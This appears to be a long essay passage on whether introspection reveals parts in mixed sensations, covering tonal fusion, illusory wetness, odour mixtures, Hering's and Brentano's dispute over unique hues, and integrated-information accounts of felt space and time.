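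The relative strength of the tones also affects how well they fuse. Külpe described an experiment with two tuning forks, each mounted on a resonance box. Weakening both tones equally did not change the fusion. When the experimenter closed only one box, the pair sounded more like a single tone, and the weaker tone seemed to become a colouring of the stronger. An overtone in a piano note is similar, since it is usually weaker than the fundamental.

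Titchener thought that tones remain fused even after a listener has analysed them. A person may know that an octave is sounding and name both notes, but as long as she listens to the octave itself, he wrote, "analysis leaves it as unitary as it was before". If he was right, two tones can be a unit in experience and still be distinguishable, so a correct count does not show that the listener hears two separate things. His view also offers an answer to the worry that attending to a chord may replace one experience with another that has more parts, because his observer can move between the blend and its notes without altering the blend. However, his evidence for this is the observer's own impression that nothing has changed.

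Experts who knew which tones were sounding disagreed over how well they fused. Stumpf held that a double octave fuses as completely as an octave, while Külpe judged from his own observation that it fuses rather less. Stumpf also thought that fusion stayed the same when each ear received only one of the tones. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus disagreed, saying that when both ears hear weak tones of 400 and 600 hertz, the upper one almost disappears into the lower, but that the two are heard clearly side by side when each ear receives one. Knowing the tones settled how many there were, but each man had to rely on introspection to judge how unified they felt.

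### Wetness without water

Insects have receptors for humidity, but researchers have found none in human skin. People still feel wetness easily, and *Skin wetness perception across body sites in children and adolescents* (2025) cites evidence that they can tell apart amounts of water that differ by as little as 0.04 millilitres, about one drop.

Titchener analysed wetness as a combination of pressure and temperature. He reported that experimenters could produce the feeling of wetness with dry materials, including flour, cotton wool and metal discs. They could also wet the skin and produce only a feeling of dry pressure or dry temperature. To imitate the clammy feel of a wet cloth, they had a person lay a finger on a loosely stretched rubber membrane and blew cold air over it at the moment of contact.

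Madison Bentley, of the same laboratory, published the best-known experiment in 1900. *Human skin wetness perception* (Filingeri and Havenith, 2015) describes how blindfolded participants dipped a sheathed finger into warm, lukewarm and cold water. No water reached the skin, but the participants clearly felt wetness, more strongly in cold water than in warm. When they learned how the experiment worked, they at first refused to believe that the finger was dry.

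Mazzone and Spence (2026), in *On the Multisensory Experience of Humidity*, describe the demonstration slightly differently. A person wears thin gloves and puts one hand in cold water and the other in warm, and only the cold hand feels wet. If warm water through a sheath also feels a little wet, as in the other description, then the feeling of wetness does not always need cold.

Later experimenters touched blindfolded people with cold, dry surfaces that cooled the skin by 0.14 to 0.41 degrees Celsius a second, as a wet surface would, and the participants reported wetness. In *Investigating the Illusion of Wetness*, Ozor-Ilo also studies cold, dry stimuli and calls wetness a compound sensation that depends on changes in skin temperature and on contact pressure.

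Experimenters can also take ingredients away. Neuroscience News' *Why Wet Feels Wet* describes how Davide Filingeri and his colleagues applied warm, neutral and cold wet stimuli to the forearms and fingertips of 13 male students. They then repeated the test with a blood-pressure cuff inflated enough to reduce activity in the A-fibres, the nerves that carry much of the information about touch and cold. Cold stimuli felt wetter than warm ones with the same amount of moisture, and the students felt less wetness with the cuff inflated. In *Decreasing the tactile interaction between skin, sweat and clothing*, Filingeri, Fournet and colleagues (2015) found that people exercising moderately felt less wet when their skin and clothing had less contact, regardless of how much they had sweated.

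*Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* (2026) found that young adults rated cold wet stimuli as wetter than old adults did, by about 21 millimetres on the rating scale. The difference was 19 millimetres for neutral wet stimuli and 11 for warm ones. The older group also rated a cold stimulus as 17 millimetres less cold. These results are consistent with cold being an ingredient of wetness, since wetness should then fade along with cold, but the comparison cannot show that the loss of one caused the loss of the other.

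There is therefore strong evidence that pressure and cold cause felt wetness, but it is less clear that they are parts of it. Mazzone and Spence note that when the usual cooling is weak, people rely more on stickiness and friction to judge wetness. *Skin wetness detection thresholds and wetness magnitude estimations* (2021) treats cold as one of the main sources of felt wetness but says there is still no conclusive model of how the senses combine. Filingeri and Havenith review an experiment by Bergmann Tiest and colleagues in which six men and six women felt wet samples of viscose and cotton wool. In some trials they could only touch the sample without moving, which left them little but temperature to go on, while in others they picked it up and handled it. The smallest difference in moisture they could detect varied about sixteenfold with the kind of contact.

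If several combinations of cues can make people feel wet, no single combination shows what the parts of wetness are, just as the two ways of producing yellow light do not show that yellow has two sets of parts. Someone who thinks wetness is a blend could reply that "wet" covers several feelings, such as a cold one and a sticky one, each with its own parts. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether cold wetness and sticky wetness feel alike or people merely use the same word for both.

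Medical Xpress' *Researchers develop the first neurophysiological model of how humans sense wetness* (2014) reports another interpretation, from a Loughborough group that included Filingeri. The group proposed that wetness may be a "perceptual illusion" that the brain produces from past experience with things people have learned are wet. On this account, Bentley's participants felt cold and pressure and interpreted them as water on the skin, so their mistake was about whether the finger was wet. We cannot tell from their reports whether they also had a distinct feeling of wetness, or only felt cold and pressure and were strongly convinced that the finger was wet.

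### Heat as a blend of warmth and cold

Titchener held that we perceive heat when the skin's warm spots and cold spots are stimulated together. Cold spots are small areas of skin where a cool touch feels cold. They do not respond to moderate warmth, but they respond again above about 45 degrees Celsius, so a hot point on a cold spot feels cold. Psychologists call this paradoxical cold. A hot surface covering a larger area therefore stimulates both kinds of spot. Titchener thought that burning heat was warmth, cold and pain combined.

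Heat generally seems simple, but Titchener said that observers could learn to analyse it. The experimenter starts with a surface at 40 degrees and warms it slowly. At first the observer feels only warmth. At about 45 degrees she also feels cold, which strengthens as the temperature rises. With practice she can distinguish the two, though each seems "coloured by the other" when she attends to it.

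Through the 1910s and 1920s, American psychologists studied the claim that the sensation of heat combines warmth and cold, and part of it has lasted. A grill of alternating warm and cool bars can feel burning hot, although none of the bars would feel that way alone. But physiologists have since found nerve endings that respond directly to high temperatures, so the skin does not need its cold spots to detect heat. A common explanation of the grill is that the warm bars weaken the nervous signal for coolness, which normally suppresses a signal for burning pain. If so, the grill feels hot because the coolness signal is weaker, and the sensation of heat need not contain any sensation of cold.

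Titchener's observers may have been accurate about what they felt, because paradoxical cold is real. But the gradual warming let them notice the cold as it arrived and then follow it, as a listener follows an overtone she has just heard alone. They could have felt cold alongside warmth throughout, without finding it within the single quality that people normally call heat.

### Naming the odours in a mixture

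Most everyday smells come from mixtures, and people are bad at identifying the odours in them. David Laing and G. W. Francis published the standard experiment in 1989. They and later researchers taught participants the odours and their names, then asked which odours were present in a mixture. *The Averaging Effect of Odorant Mixing* reports that Laing and Francis found success rates of 55 per cent with one odour, 12 per cent with two, 6 per cent with three and 3 per cent with four.

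The first figure shows that participants often failed to identify even a single odour. Poor memory for names must therefore explain some of the failures with mixtures, but it does not explain all of them. If success meant identifying every ingredient, and each odour were as easy to name in a mixture as alone, participants should have succeeded with about 30 per cent of the pairs, 17 per cent of the triplets and 9 per cent of the mixtures of four. They succeeded less than half as often, so mixing made the odours harder to identify.

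Later experiments used mixtures of more odours. According to the 2014 review *The perception of odor objects in everyday life*, people can hardly identify more than three odours in a mixture of up to eight. With familiar odours, such as those of common foods and household products, untrained people can identify no more than four, and trained people have about the same limit.

This limit may arise partly because information is lost before introspection. The human nose has about 330 types of odour receptor, each of which responds to many substances, so the patterns produced by different ingredients overlap. *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned* (2019) analyses a model in which the brain identifies an odour from the small set of receptor types that it activates most readily. If that set has eight members and a person knows 1,000 odours,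 even a perfect decoder could identify no more than six of them in a mixture. People fall short of this theoretical maximum, but the comparison shows that they are not failing to use a large amount of information about ingredients.

*Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* (2018) applies a similar calculation to much larger mixtures. It suggests that mixtures of more than about 35 equally strong odorants would exceed the nose's capacity and become indistinguishable, an "olfactory white" like the white of mixed lights. This figure is rough, but experiments have given a similar one. On this account, a person cannot pick out the odorants in such a mixture because her nose does not send that information to her brain, not because she overlooks it.

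Some mixtures with only two ingredients also smell like neither. *Detection of odorants in odour mixtures among healthy people and patients* (2025) distinguishes elemental perception, in which a person perceives the components, from configural perception, in which the mixture has its own specific smell. In rats, mixtures of two similar substances tend to produce a new smell, while the components of dissimilar mixtures tend to remain recognisable. Experimenters have also found that people can recognise the components of dissimilar mixtures, but some mixtures behave in the opposite way, so nobody can yet predict from the recipe alone which kind of perception will occur.

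### What experts gain from training

Perfumers and wine tasters have practised for years and, unlike the observers of afterimages in Titchener's dark room, can often check their answers, so they might be expected to do much better. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* (2013) describes several comparisons in which wine or beer experts were better than novices at remembering odours or telling them apart. In one, sommeliers were better than untrained people at discriminating eugenol, which smells of cloves, and citral, which smells of lemon, when the two were mixed. The sommeliers said they seldom met either odour at work, and the experimenters concluded that learning to discriminate some odours carries over to others. Novice beer drinkers also improve with experience.

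This shows that practice sharpens smell, but an observer can discriminate two mixtures without analysing either. A sommelier may notice that two samples differ without knowing which ingredient is responsible. Reports that some experts can distinguish 10,000 or 15,000 odours have the same weakness as Titchener's tally of sensations.

Training also does not seem to raise the limit of three or four odours much. An expert who lists eight aromas in a wine is therefore probably doing more than picking eight components out of one sniff. She may sniff several times and attend to something different each time. She may also recognise the kind of wine from its overall smell and remember which aromas people usually find in it. This skill can make her descriptions reliable, but her knowledge of the components then comes from what she has learned about similar wines.

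Experts may also have experiences that novices do not. A mixture of cloves and lemon that once had a single unfamiliar smell may, after enough practice with the two, begin to smell like cloves and lemon. The Gestalt psychologists raised this possibility about Titchener's trained observers, and, as with the difference tone, an expert's better score cannot rule it out.

### Flavour and the pinched nose

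Holding the nose separates the taste of food from its smell. Titchener observed that people who hold their noses cannot distinguish a piece of apple from raw potato, or vinegar from claret, and that most meats and vegetables have no taste at all. Food in the mouth releases vapours that reach the nose through the back of the mouth, especially during swallowing, but people attribute the resulting sensation to the tongue. For the same reason, they think a cold has spoiled their sense of taste when mucus has blocked their nose.

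Titchener thought people confuse tastes with smells because the two are very similar in quality. He argued that nobody would confuse a colour with a tone, so people could not confuse taste with smell unless the two were alike. But the confusion may instead be about where the sensation comes from. The flavour arrives while the tongue is touching and moving the food, so people may place all of it in the mouth even if tastes and smells are quite different.

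Pinching the nose reveals the contribution of smell, which attention usually misses, because it removes one source and lets the person notice what has gone. She does not have to find a smell within the flavour of the apple. Before pinching her nose, she could have been fully aware of the apple flavour and mistaken only about which sense organ supplied it, which is a fact about her body. Lemonade is easier to analyse than apple because its sweetness and sourness are familiar separately, and most people can find both in it without blocking anything.

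### Ingredients and parts

In all these experiments the recipe describes the stimulus, and an ingredient of the stimulus can be absent from the experience. Titchener gave examples of odours that cancel out when mixed in the right proportions. The smell of red rubber neutralises those of cedarwood and beeswax, among others, and doctors used balsam of Peru to counter the smell of iodoform, a disinfectant. Someone who smells almost nothing from a bottle containing rubber and cedarwood is inhaling odours from both, but it would be strange to conclude that her faint impression must have a rubber part and a cedarwood part.

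An experience can also have features that match no ingredient. The difference tone is a third note that neither flute plays, and Bentley's participants felt wetness although their skin was dry. *Quality-space theory in olfaction* (2014) notes that mixtures of odorous molecules frequently have qualities that their components lack. A person who reported only the components of such a mixture would get a perfect score despite leaving out its most obvious quality.

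Titchener's stimulus error is therefore a constant risk in experiments with mixtures. The experimenter rewards the observer for naming what is in the bottle, which encourages her to use any clue to its contents, including clues unrelated to how the mixture smells to her. If she fails, the cause may be her receptors, the way her brain combines their signals, or her introspection. Her score is the same in all three cases, but only a failure of introspection would mean that her experience had parts she missed.

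Besides his photographic layers, Lee uses a perfume of several scents and a dish of several flavours as models of hidden parts. These illustrations are helpful, but a change in the whole when a component is missing is not evidence of a hidden part. Leaving the clove out of a perfume would change its smell if the smell had a clove part, but it would also do so if each mixture produced its own single smell with no parts.

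## Whether mixed colours look mixed

Experimenters can mix lights as exactly as they mix tones, but observers cannot learn to see the separate lights in a mixture. A perfumer may learn to notice the clove in a blend, but even a practised observer cannot notice the red light in a yellow made from red and green light, because the eye sends the brain the same signal for this mixture as for a matching pure yellow light.

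### Why two different lights can look the same

The eye has three types of cone cell, L, M and S, named for the long, middle and short wavelengths they absorb best. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* gives these wavelengths as 560, 530 and 425 nanometres. How strongly a cone responds depends on how much light it absorbs, whatever the wavelength of that light. A dim light close to the wavelength an L cone absorbs best can therefore have exactly the same effect on it as a brighter light further away in wavelength.

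When several wavelengths arrive together, each cone adds up what it absorbs from them. A mixture matches a single light if it produces the same total in each type of cone. The numbers below are invented to keep the sums easy, and they leave out the S cones, which hardly respond to these lights.

| Light | Effect on L cones | Effect on M cones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at 589 nm (yellow) | 10 | 6 |
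| 0.5 units at 545 nm (green) | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 units at 670 nm (red) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Green and red together | 10 | 6 |

The totals agree, so every later stage of the visual system receives the same signals in both cases. Colour scientists call such pairs of lights metamers. An observer who finds no red or green in the mixture has not overlooked anything, because the signals leaving her cones carry no trace of the separate lights.

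This explains why the two lights look alike, but not why they look yellow, or why yellow seems to contain neither red nor green. Thomas Young proposed and Helmholtz developed a theory that offered an answer. As Hurvich and Jameson (1957) describe it in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, each type of cone has its own nerve fibres and its own sensation of red, green or blue. Equal red and green sensations make yellow, and all three make white. If that were right, yellow would have two parts that nobody can notice.

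Hurvich and Jameson thought that colour blindness made it unlikely that yellow consists of a red sensation and a green one. Some people see only reds and greens and cannot distinguish yellows from blues. If yellow were made up of red and green sensations, it is hard to see how these people could have both and lack yellow. According to Arstila's *What makes unique hues unique?*, Helmholtz himself held that all colour sensations are simple, because people cannot separate elements in a colour as they can separate the pitch of a sound from its timbre.

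### Hering and Brentano on green

A colour may look mixed even when the light is not. Light of a single wavelength can look orange, and many people say that this orange is both reddish and yellowish. In 1878 Hering based a rival theory on such judgements. He held that red, yellow, green and blue are unique hues and that every other hue, which psychologists now call a binary hue, looks like a combination of two of them. He also claimed that red and green exclude each other, as do yellow and blue, so people see reddish blues and greenish blues but never a reddish green.

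Brentano agreed with Hering about orange but disagreed about green, which he thought looked composed of blue and yellow. Hämmerli and Massin (2017) explain in *Is Purple a Red and Blue Chessboard?* that he had considered the objection that this judgement came from knowing how paints mix. He noted that painters do not simply describe a colour by the pigments they mixed to make it. They get a grey from red and green without calling it a reddish green, and a green from black and yellow without calling it a yellowish black. Arstila adds that Brentano worked on the question for years and, when critics said his introspection was poor, replied that artists he knew shared his doubts about green. Goethe, who spent decades studying colours as people experience them, had also denied that green was a primary colour.

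Titchener disagreed with both men and thought that observers could not analyse even an orange-red. So one experienced observer found orange mixed and green pure, another found both mixed, and a third found neither mixed.

Brentano offered arguments as well as reports, including one against the idea that orange is a simple quality lying between red and yellow. He argued that if lying between two things made something seem composed of them, people would take the note C sharp for a chord of C and D, and would think half past one less simple than one o'clock, but nobody does either. This is a good argument that being in between is not enough to make a quality seem mixed. It doesn't show that orange is mixed, because something else might make it seem so.

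Brentano's other argument was that, if orange is merely intermediate, there is no reason for the series from yellow to red to stop at either end. It could continue past red to purple, which would make red intermediate between orange and purple. Brentano thought this absurd because it removed the distinction between end hues and intermediate ones. But Arstila accepts this conclusion. He holds that the hues form a continuous circle on which no point is special, so the argument works only against someone who already believes that some hues are special.

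Brentano thought it obvious that two colours cannot fill the same place at the same time, so he had to explain how purple could contain both red and blue. He proposed that a purple patch in experience is a kind of chessboard of red and blue squares, each too small to notice. On this account, introspection reveals that purple contains red and blue but not how they are arranged.

Hämmerli and Massin object that Brentano believed colours exist only in being perceived, yet his theory included coloured tiles that nobody perceives. Nobody could say whether the tiles were square or hexagonal, or whether they moved. Hämmerli and Massin propose instead that purple has non-spatial red and blue parts, which we perceive distinctly. Their proposal avoids the unperceived tiles, but it relies even more heavily on the claim that red and blue can plainly be found in purple, which Titchener denied.

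More careful looking was unlikely to settle the disagreement between Hering and Brentano about green. Green may have looked different to each of them, or it may have looked the same and they described it differently. To tell which, an experimenter would need a task whose outcome depended on how green looked but did not require observers to use the disputed words. Most of the experiments that followed required observers to use those words.

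### Scaling hues

In a hue-scaling experiment, an observer looks at a series of colours and estimates how much of each unique hue is in each colour. She might say that a turquoise is 40 per cent blue and 60 per cent green. People find this easy and can describe the whole circle of hues in this way. At four points on the circle, they report only one hue. The psychologists Israel Abramov and James Gordon wrote in 1994 that they found it "virtually impossible" to think of scaling hues in any other terms.

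*Empirical evidence for unique hues?* (Bosten and Boehm, 2014) was the first proper test of whether people can describe colours as mixtures of hues other than red, yellow, green and blue. One group rated the proportions of those four hues in each colour, and another rated the proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime. Arstila reports that people did just as well with the second set. The hues people identified as unique, or unmixed, also shifted with the colour terms in the instructions.

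Someone using the second set will describe a pure red as partly orange and partly purple. Most people would say that she had located red between two reference colours, not that red is made of orange and purple. But someone who calls orange half red and half yellow is describing it with the same kind of percentages, so the percentages alone cannot show that orange has parts either.

In a related experiment in 1966, Sternheim and Boynton asked nine people in Rochester, New York, to describe all the hues with as few colour names as possible. They needed red, yellow and green but could do without orange. This seems to favour Hering, since on Brentano's view they should have been able to do without green. But all nine were students and probably native English speakers. The psychologist Kimberly Jameson has since argued that people could describe the hues equally well as proportions of red, yellow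 and blue.

### Cancelling hues

Hurvich and Jameson wanted a measurement that did not depend on estimating percentages. They reasoned that if yellow and blue exclude each other, the amount of blue light needed to remove the yellow from a colour should measure how yellow it was. They could measure redness and greenness in the same way.

A light of 550 nanometres looks yellowish green. The observer adds blue light of a fixed wavelength until the patch looks neither yellow nor blue, which leaves green. She then starts again with the original light and adds red until the patch looks neither red nor green, which leaves yellow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first step gives a yellow value of 0.2 and the second a green value of 0.3 on a common scale. Hurvich and Jameson's "hue coefficient" for yellow is the yellow value divided by the sum of the two, here 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent.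 The hue is therefore described as 40 per cent yellow and 60 per cent green.

They also measured how much whiteness each wavelength produced. If the white value at 550 nanometres were 1.0, a coloured response of 0.5 would be a third of the total response (0.5 ÷ 1.5). They found that the coloured share is relatively low at 550 nanometres, and light of that wavelength looks paler than light at 440 or 670.

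Repeating the procedure across the spectrum gave two curves for each of the two observers. The red–green curve crosses zero at two wavelengths, where the light looks pure blue or pure yellow. The yellow–blue curve crosses zero where the light looks pure green. No wavelength looks pure red, because even the longest wavelengths look slightly yellowish.

These curves made Hering's theory precise, and many people took them as proof of it. But the procedure is a poor test of whether orange has a red part. The amount of cold water needed to make a warm bath feel neither warm nor cool measures how warm the bath was, but that does not mean the warmth was a separate part of the sensation. Similarly, adding green light to orange light may move the colour past yellow and towards green without removing a red component.

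The method also could not have settled the dispute with Brentano because, as Hämmerli and Massin note, it assumes that green is simple. To an observer who saw green as Brentano did, any green would look both yellow and blue, so she could not follow the instruction to stop when the patch looked green but neither yellow nor blue. Arstila makes a similar point about the starting hues. The experimenters first find each observer's unique hues and then use them to cancel one another, although an observer could presumably also cancel purple with lime.

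Soon afterwards, physiologists seemed to find the mechanism when they recorded from cells on the pathway from the eye to the cortex that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit, as a red–green or yellow–blue channel should. But Webster (2020) explains in *The Verriest Lecture* that the cells do not match these hues. One main group compares the signals of L and M cones and distinguishes colours along a line from red to blue-green. The other compares the signals of S cones with those of the other two types and distinguishes colours along a line from purple to yellow-green. Unique yellow and unique blue lie about midway between these two lines. Cells in the cortex vary widely in the hue they respond to best, so it seems that no light could activate a single "yellow" channel by itself.

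Knoblauch and Shevell found a similar mismatch by changing the response of one type of cone at a time while observers cancelled hues. In the yellow–blue task, signals from the S cones sometimes opposed those from the other cones and sometimes reinforced them. They concluded that no type of cone is tied to a fixed hue sensation.

None of this directly shows how orange looks, because we could find a red part in orange by introspection whatever the early cells were doing. But many philosophers had relied on these cells to support a claim that introspection alone had failed to establish, and the cells do not support it.

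### Whether unique hues behave differently from other hues

People with normal colour vision disagree a good deal about which lights are pure. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* reports that their choices of unique green range from 490 to 555 nanometres. Some people's unique green is therefore within the range where others put unique blue (458 to 495) or unique yellow (544 to 594). In one group of 50 people, 5 chose 490 nanometres, 38 chose between 500 and 507, and 7 chose 513 or 517.

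Because of this spread, the same light can look pure green to one person and bluish to another, and neither can correct the other. The spread does not refute Hering, who could say that each person has four pure hues and that different lights produce them in different people.

A more damaging finding, reported by Webster, is that the lights people choose for the different colours vary independently of one another. If balanced orange is the hue that looks equally red and yellow, someone whose pure red is yellower than average should tend to choose a yellower orange too. The finding suggests that people do not find orange by balancing a red component against a yellow one, although they might just be choosing an orange they remember from fruit or paint.

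Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, asked 50 people to choose both kinds of hue and found no difference in how consistently they chose. One might have expected unique hues to be chosen more consistently, since it should be easier to notice a trace of another hue than to judge when two hues are equally present. According to *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* (2019), the hue that people call pure also depends on the samples they choose from, shifting towards the more saturated ones.

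Memory experiments have given conflicting results. The Dani of New Guinea have only two colour terms and no names for the unique hues, yet in 1972 Eleanor Heider and Donald Olivier reported that they remembered chips of those hues better than other chips. But when Davidoff, Davies and Roberson tested the Berinmo, whose five colour terms do not match the English ones, the Berinmo best remembered the chips that fitted their own terms.

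Some results do favour the unique hues. Witzel and colleagues (2019), in *Red yellow green and blue are not particularly colorful*, cite work in which people judged the unique hues to differ more from one another than the intermediate hues do. Forder and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, measured electrical activity at the scalp and found that one response, about 230 milliseconds after a colour appeared, peaked earlier for unique hues than for intermediate ones. They place this response after the perceptual stage of processing, so it could reflect how quickly people categorise a familiar kind of colour. They leave open whether its source is innate wiring, language or the environment.

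### Hering's theory outside the industrialised world

Most of these observers learned at school that red, yellow, green and blue are basic colours, so Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson tried a version of hue cancellation with the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon (*Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, 2022). The Tsimane' language has a word close to "red" and words that cover green and blue, but no agreed word for "yellow". They showed people coloured chips ranging from red through orange, yellow and brown to green, and asked for the chip that was least red and least green. If the person then called the chip red or green, the researchers asked again.

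Nearly all of the 21 English speakers chose from a small group of yellows. The 58 Tsimane' speakers chose chips from a much wider range. Thirty-one of the Tsimane' speakers also spoke Spanish, and those who used *amarillo* consistently for yellow performed much like people who spoke only Tsimane'. Conway and colleagues conclude that the special status of the unique hues comes from how people use colour in Western culture, and that having a word for yellow is not enough to produce it.

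They checked that both groups understood the question. The two groups most often picked the same chip as the best red, and the same chip as the best green. But agreement was weaker for green, where 90 per cent of English speakers and 42 per cent of Tsimane' speakers picked the most popular chip, and the groups differed in the range of chips they called red. This matters because "neither red nor green" has two meanings. It may mean a colour without any reddish or greenish tinge, as Hering intended, or a colour that one would not call red or green, which would include many oranges and browns. If some Tsimane' speakers understood it in the second way, their answers show little about how mixed the chips looked to them.

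The experiment is stronger as a reply to one argument for Hering's theory. Supporters had pointed out that people easily choose a yellow that is neither reddish nor greenish, and that they all choose much the same one. They took this as a sign of innate wiring. If the agreement disappears among people with a different language and education, it can't support that conclusion.

Other support for the theory has also weakened. Hurvich and Jameson attributed afterimages to the rebound of an opponent process, which would make people see green after staring at red. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) compared afterimages with predictions from Hering's pairs and, as its title indicates, rejects this explanation.

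Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, regard the behavioural evidence consistent with Hering's theory as abundant, while accepting that nobody has found matching wiring in the cortex. They scanned the brains of ten people looking at eight hues, including each person's own unique hues. In different blocks, the participants rated how much red, yellow, green or blue each colour contained. Similar hues produced similar patterns of activity in and around hV4, a colour-selective region of the visual cortex, whatever the person was rating. Frontal and parietal areas showed patterns like those Hering's theory predicts, and these patterns changed with the task.

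One natural reading of the scans is that the visual cortex represents the hue, and other areas work out how reddish it is when someone needs to know. If so, the reddishness of orange is a judgement about the colour. Someone who thinks orange has felt parts could reply that rating its redness directs attention to a part that was already there, just as listening for a note in a chord does. Both explanations fit the scans.

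### What "looks reddish" reports

Brentano took "orange looks reddish" to mean that orange has a red part. This is the simplest reading, and it explains why orange strikes people differently from C sharp. But it fits poorly with the finding that people's choices of orange do not follow their choices of red and yellow. It also doesn't explain why, if Titchener was right, no one can concentrate on the red in an orange-red the way a listener can concentrate on one note of a chord.

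"Reddish" could instead describe a direction. Orange would be reddish because it lies on red's side of yellow, whether or not it contains any red. This explains why scaling works as well with teal, purple, orange and lime as with the usual four hues. Arstila uses it to explain why nobody sees a reddish green, since any path round the hue circle from red to green passes through yellow or blue. It does not explain why people say that orange is a reddish yellow but hardly ever say that red is a purplish orange.

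According to Arstila, people describe a hue in terms of the nearest hues that are important in their thought and language. Brentano did not count green among his basic hues, so he described it in terms of blue and yellow. Arstila counts orange among his own, and says he sees particular oranges as reddish-orange or yellowish-orange, never as red and yellow together. Mizrahi, in *Is colour composition phenomenal?*, goes further and treats the division of colours into mixed and unmixed as a convention.

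Brentano's example also raises a difficulty for Arstila's appeal to names. Musicians name the note between C and D after its neighbours, as C sharp or D flat, but do not hear C and D in it. So naming something after its neighbours is not enough to make it seem composed of them. Arstila could answer that red and yellow are far more distinctive to most people than C and D are, but he would then rely on how the colours look as well as on their names. Convention cannot be the whole explanation either, because no convention would persuade people that orange is bluish.

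On the simplest account, similarity determines which hues are near a given colour, and language and habit determine which of those hues people use as landmarks. This explains the results of hue scaling and hue cancellation experiments without assuming that orange has parts, though it does not rule them out. It also weakens the case that unique hues are simple, since a hue may seem pure only because it serves as a landmark. Hering and Brentano could have seen exactly the same green, with Hering using it as a landmark and Brentano describing it by its similarity to blue and yellow.

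## What introspection shows about space and time, and where it stops

Hering, Brentano and Titchener disagreed about whether orange has parts, but none of them would have doubted that the left half of a painting is part of what someone sees when looking at the whole. People find parts in felt space without training, and in felt time with more effort. Researchers in integrated information theory think that colours have a structure too, but they have started with space and time because there they can compare their analysis with what people notice.

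### Regions of felt space

A clear night sky or a blank sheet of paper feels spread out even though nothing on it stands out. This felt spread, with its regions, places and distances, is spatial extendedness. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, try to describe it without taking space for granted. They start from the regions a person can pick out, which they call spots. A spot may be as small as a star or as large as the whole sky, and it need not contain anything noticeable. They argue that if a bright mark appears on a dark sheet, a dark spot of the same size must already have been there, because the mark appears somewhere.

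They describe three relations between spots:

- Inclusion means that a spot contains smaller spots and lies inside larger ones.
- Connection means that for any spot there is another that partly overlaps it, and that the overlap is itself a spot.
- Fusion means that two spots overlapping in this way together make up a further spot, which covers both of them and nothing else.

Fusion in this sense is unrelated to Stumpf's blending of tones, and "joining" is a clearer name for it. The relations have exceptions at the two extremes, because nothing contains the whole field and the smallest points have nothing inside them.

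Haun and Tononi derive the other features of felt space from these relations. Suppose a reader sees "cat" and "dog" on one line of a page. To keep the example small, suppose the line has room for twelve letters, with "cat" in places 2 to 4 and "dog" in places 9 to 11. Every unbroken stretch of the line is a spot, and the smallest spot is one letter wide.

| Feature | Definition | For "cat" |
|---|---|---|
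| Region | All the spots that it contains | Three single letters, two pairs and the whole word |
| Size | The number of those spots | 6 |
| Location | All the spots that contain it | The 18 stretches that begin at place 1 or 2 and end at place 4 or later |
| Boundary | The smallest spots that partly overlap it | Places 1–2 and places 4–5 |

The distance between the two words is derived from the smallest spot that contains them both. That spot runs from place 2 to place 11, so it is ten letters wide and contains 55 spots (ten single letters, nine pairs and so on). If the printer moves "dog" to places 6 to 8, the smallest spot containing both words is only seven letters wide and contains 28 spots, so the words are closer together. This derivation uses only facts about which spots contain which others.

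The definition works well for points but gives odd results for anything larger. The smallest stretch containing both words includes the words themselves, so two long words count as further apart than two short words with the same space between them. Few readers would describe them that way. A better measure might be the smallest spot that partly overlaps both words. In the first arrangement, this spot runs from the "t" of "cat" to the "d" of "dog", and it would stay the same size if the words were longer but the gap were the same.

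### Moments of felt time

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, extend this approach to temporal flow, the felt passage of moments within the present. One example is the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short notes and then a long, lower one. When the long note sounds, the listener still experiences the short notes, although they seem to have moved back. Otherwise she would hear one note at a time and never a melody. She may sometimes also feel the next note coming, less vividly.

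Comolatti and colleagues call the parts of the experience of time moments. A moment may be a single note, a pause, a note with the pause after it, or the whole present. Each moment seems to slip away from now towards then, whereas spots in space stay where they are. Moments therefore include, overlap and join one another in an order.

Suppose the four notes are numbered 1 to 4 and note 4 is sounding now. The moment containing notes 2 and 3 overlaps the moment containing notes 3 and 4 on note 3, and together they form a longer moment from note 2 to note 4. The longer moment begins with notes 2 and 3 and ends with notes 3 and 4, so the first pair comes before the second, and the listener cannot hear them in the opposite order. A reader, by contrast, can move her attention along a line of print in either direction.

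The remaining features follow much as they do for space. The duration of a moment depends on how many instants it contains, where an instant is the shortest moment a person can distinguish. The interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects to both. Between notes 1 and 4, it runs from the last instant of note 1 to the first instant of note 4. The same kind of measure would also give a better account of the distance between words.

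Comolatti and colleagues think introspection clearly reveals that the present has some duration, but that estimating this duration is "no easy task". Estimates differ by up to a factor of forty. James thought that the present could last as long as 12 seconds. Other researchers put it at about 3 seconds, partly because people can impose a rhythm on identical sounds only up to roughly that length. Experiments with briefly presented stimuli gave 750 milliseconds, and some philosophers have suggested 300.

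The estimates differ partly because researchers used different criteria and may have measured different things. But the length of the present affects what a listener experiences at once. At the tempo Beethoven marked, the three short notes last about four-tenths of a second. If the present lasted 300 milliseconds, the first note would drop out by the time the long note was well under way, and the listener would never experience all four notes together. If it lasted 3 seconds, she would experience all four and several more. If introspection shows her the contents of the present in any detail, she should be able to tell which is true, yet careful writers have not agreed.

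Experimenters estimate the length of an instant with perceptual tests rather than introspection alone. They find the shortest gap at which people can tell that one stimulus came before another, or the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Comolatti and colleagues report results between 10 and 60 milliseconds, depending on the method.

### Why parts of space are easier to find than parts of red

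A reader can attend to the left half of a page and then to the right half, or narrow her attention from the page to a line and then to a letter. Someone else can tell her where to attend, and she can go back to check. Titchener could not do the same with the red in an orange-red, because he found no red there to attend to. Haun and Tononi suggest that the brain can direct attention precisely to a place but not to a component of a colour.

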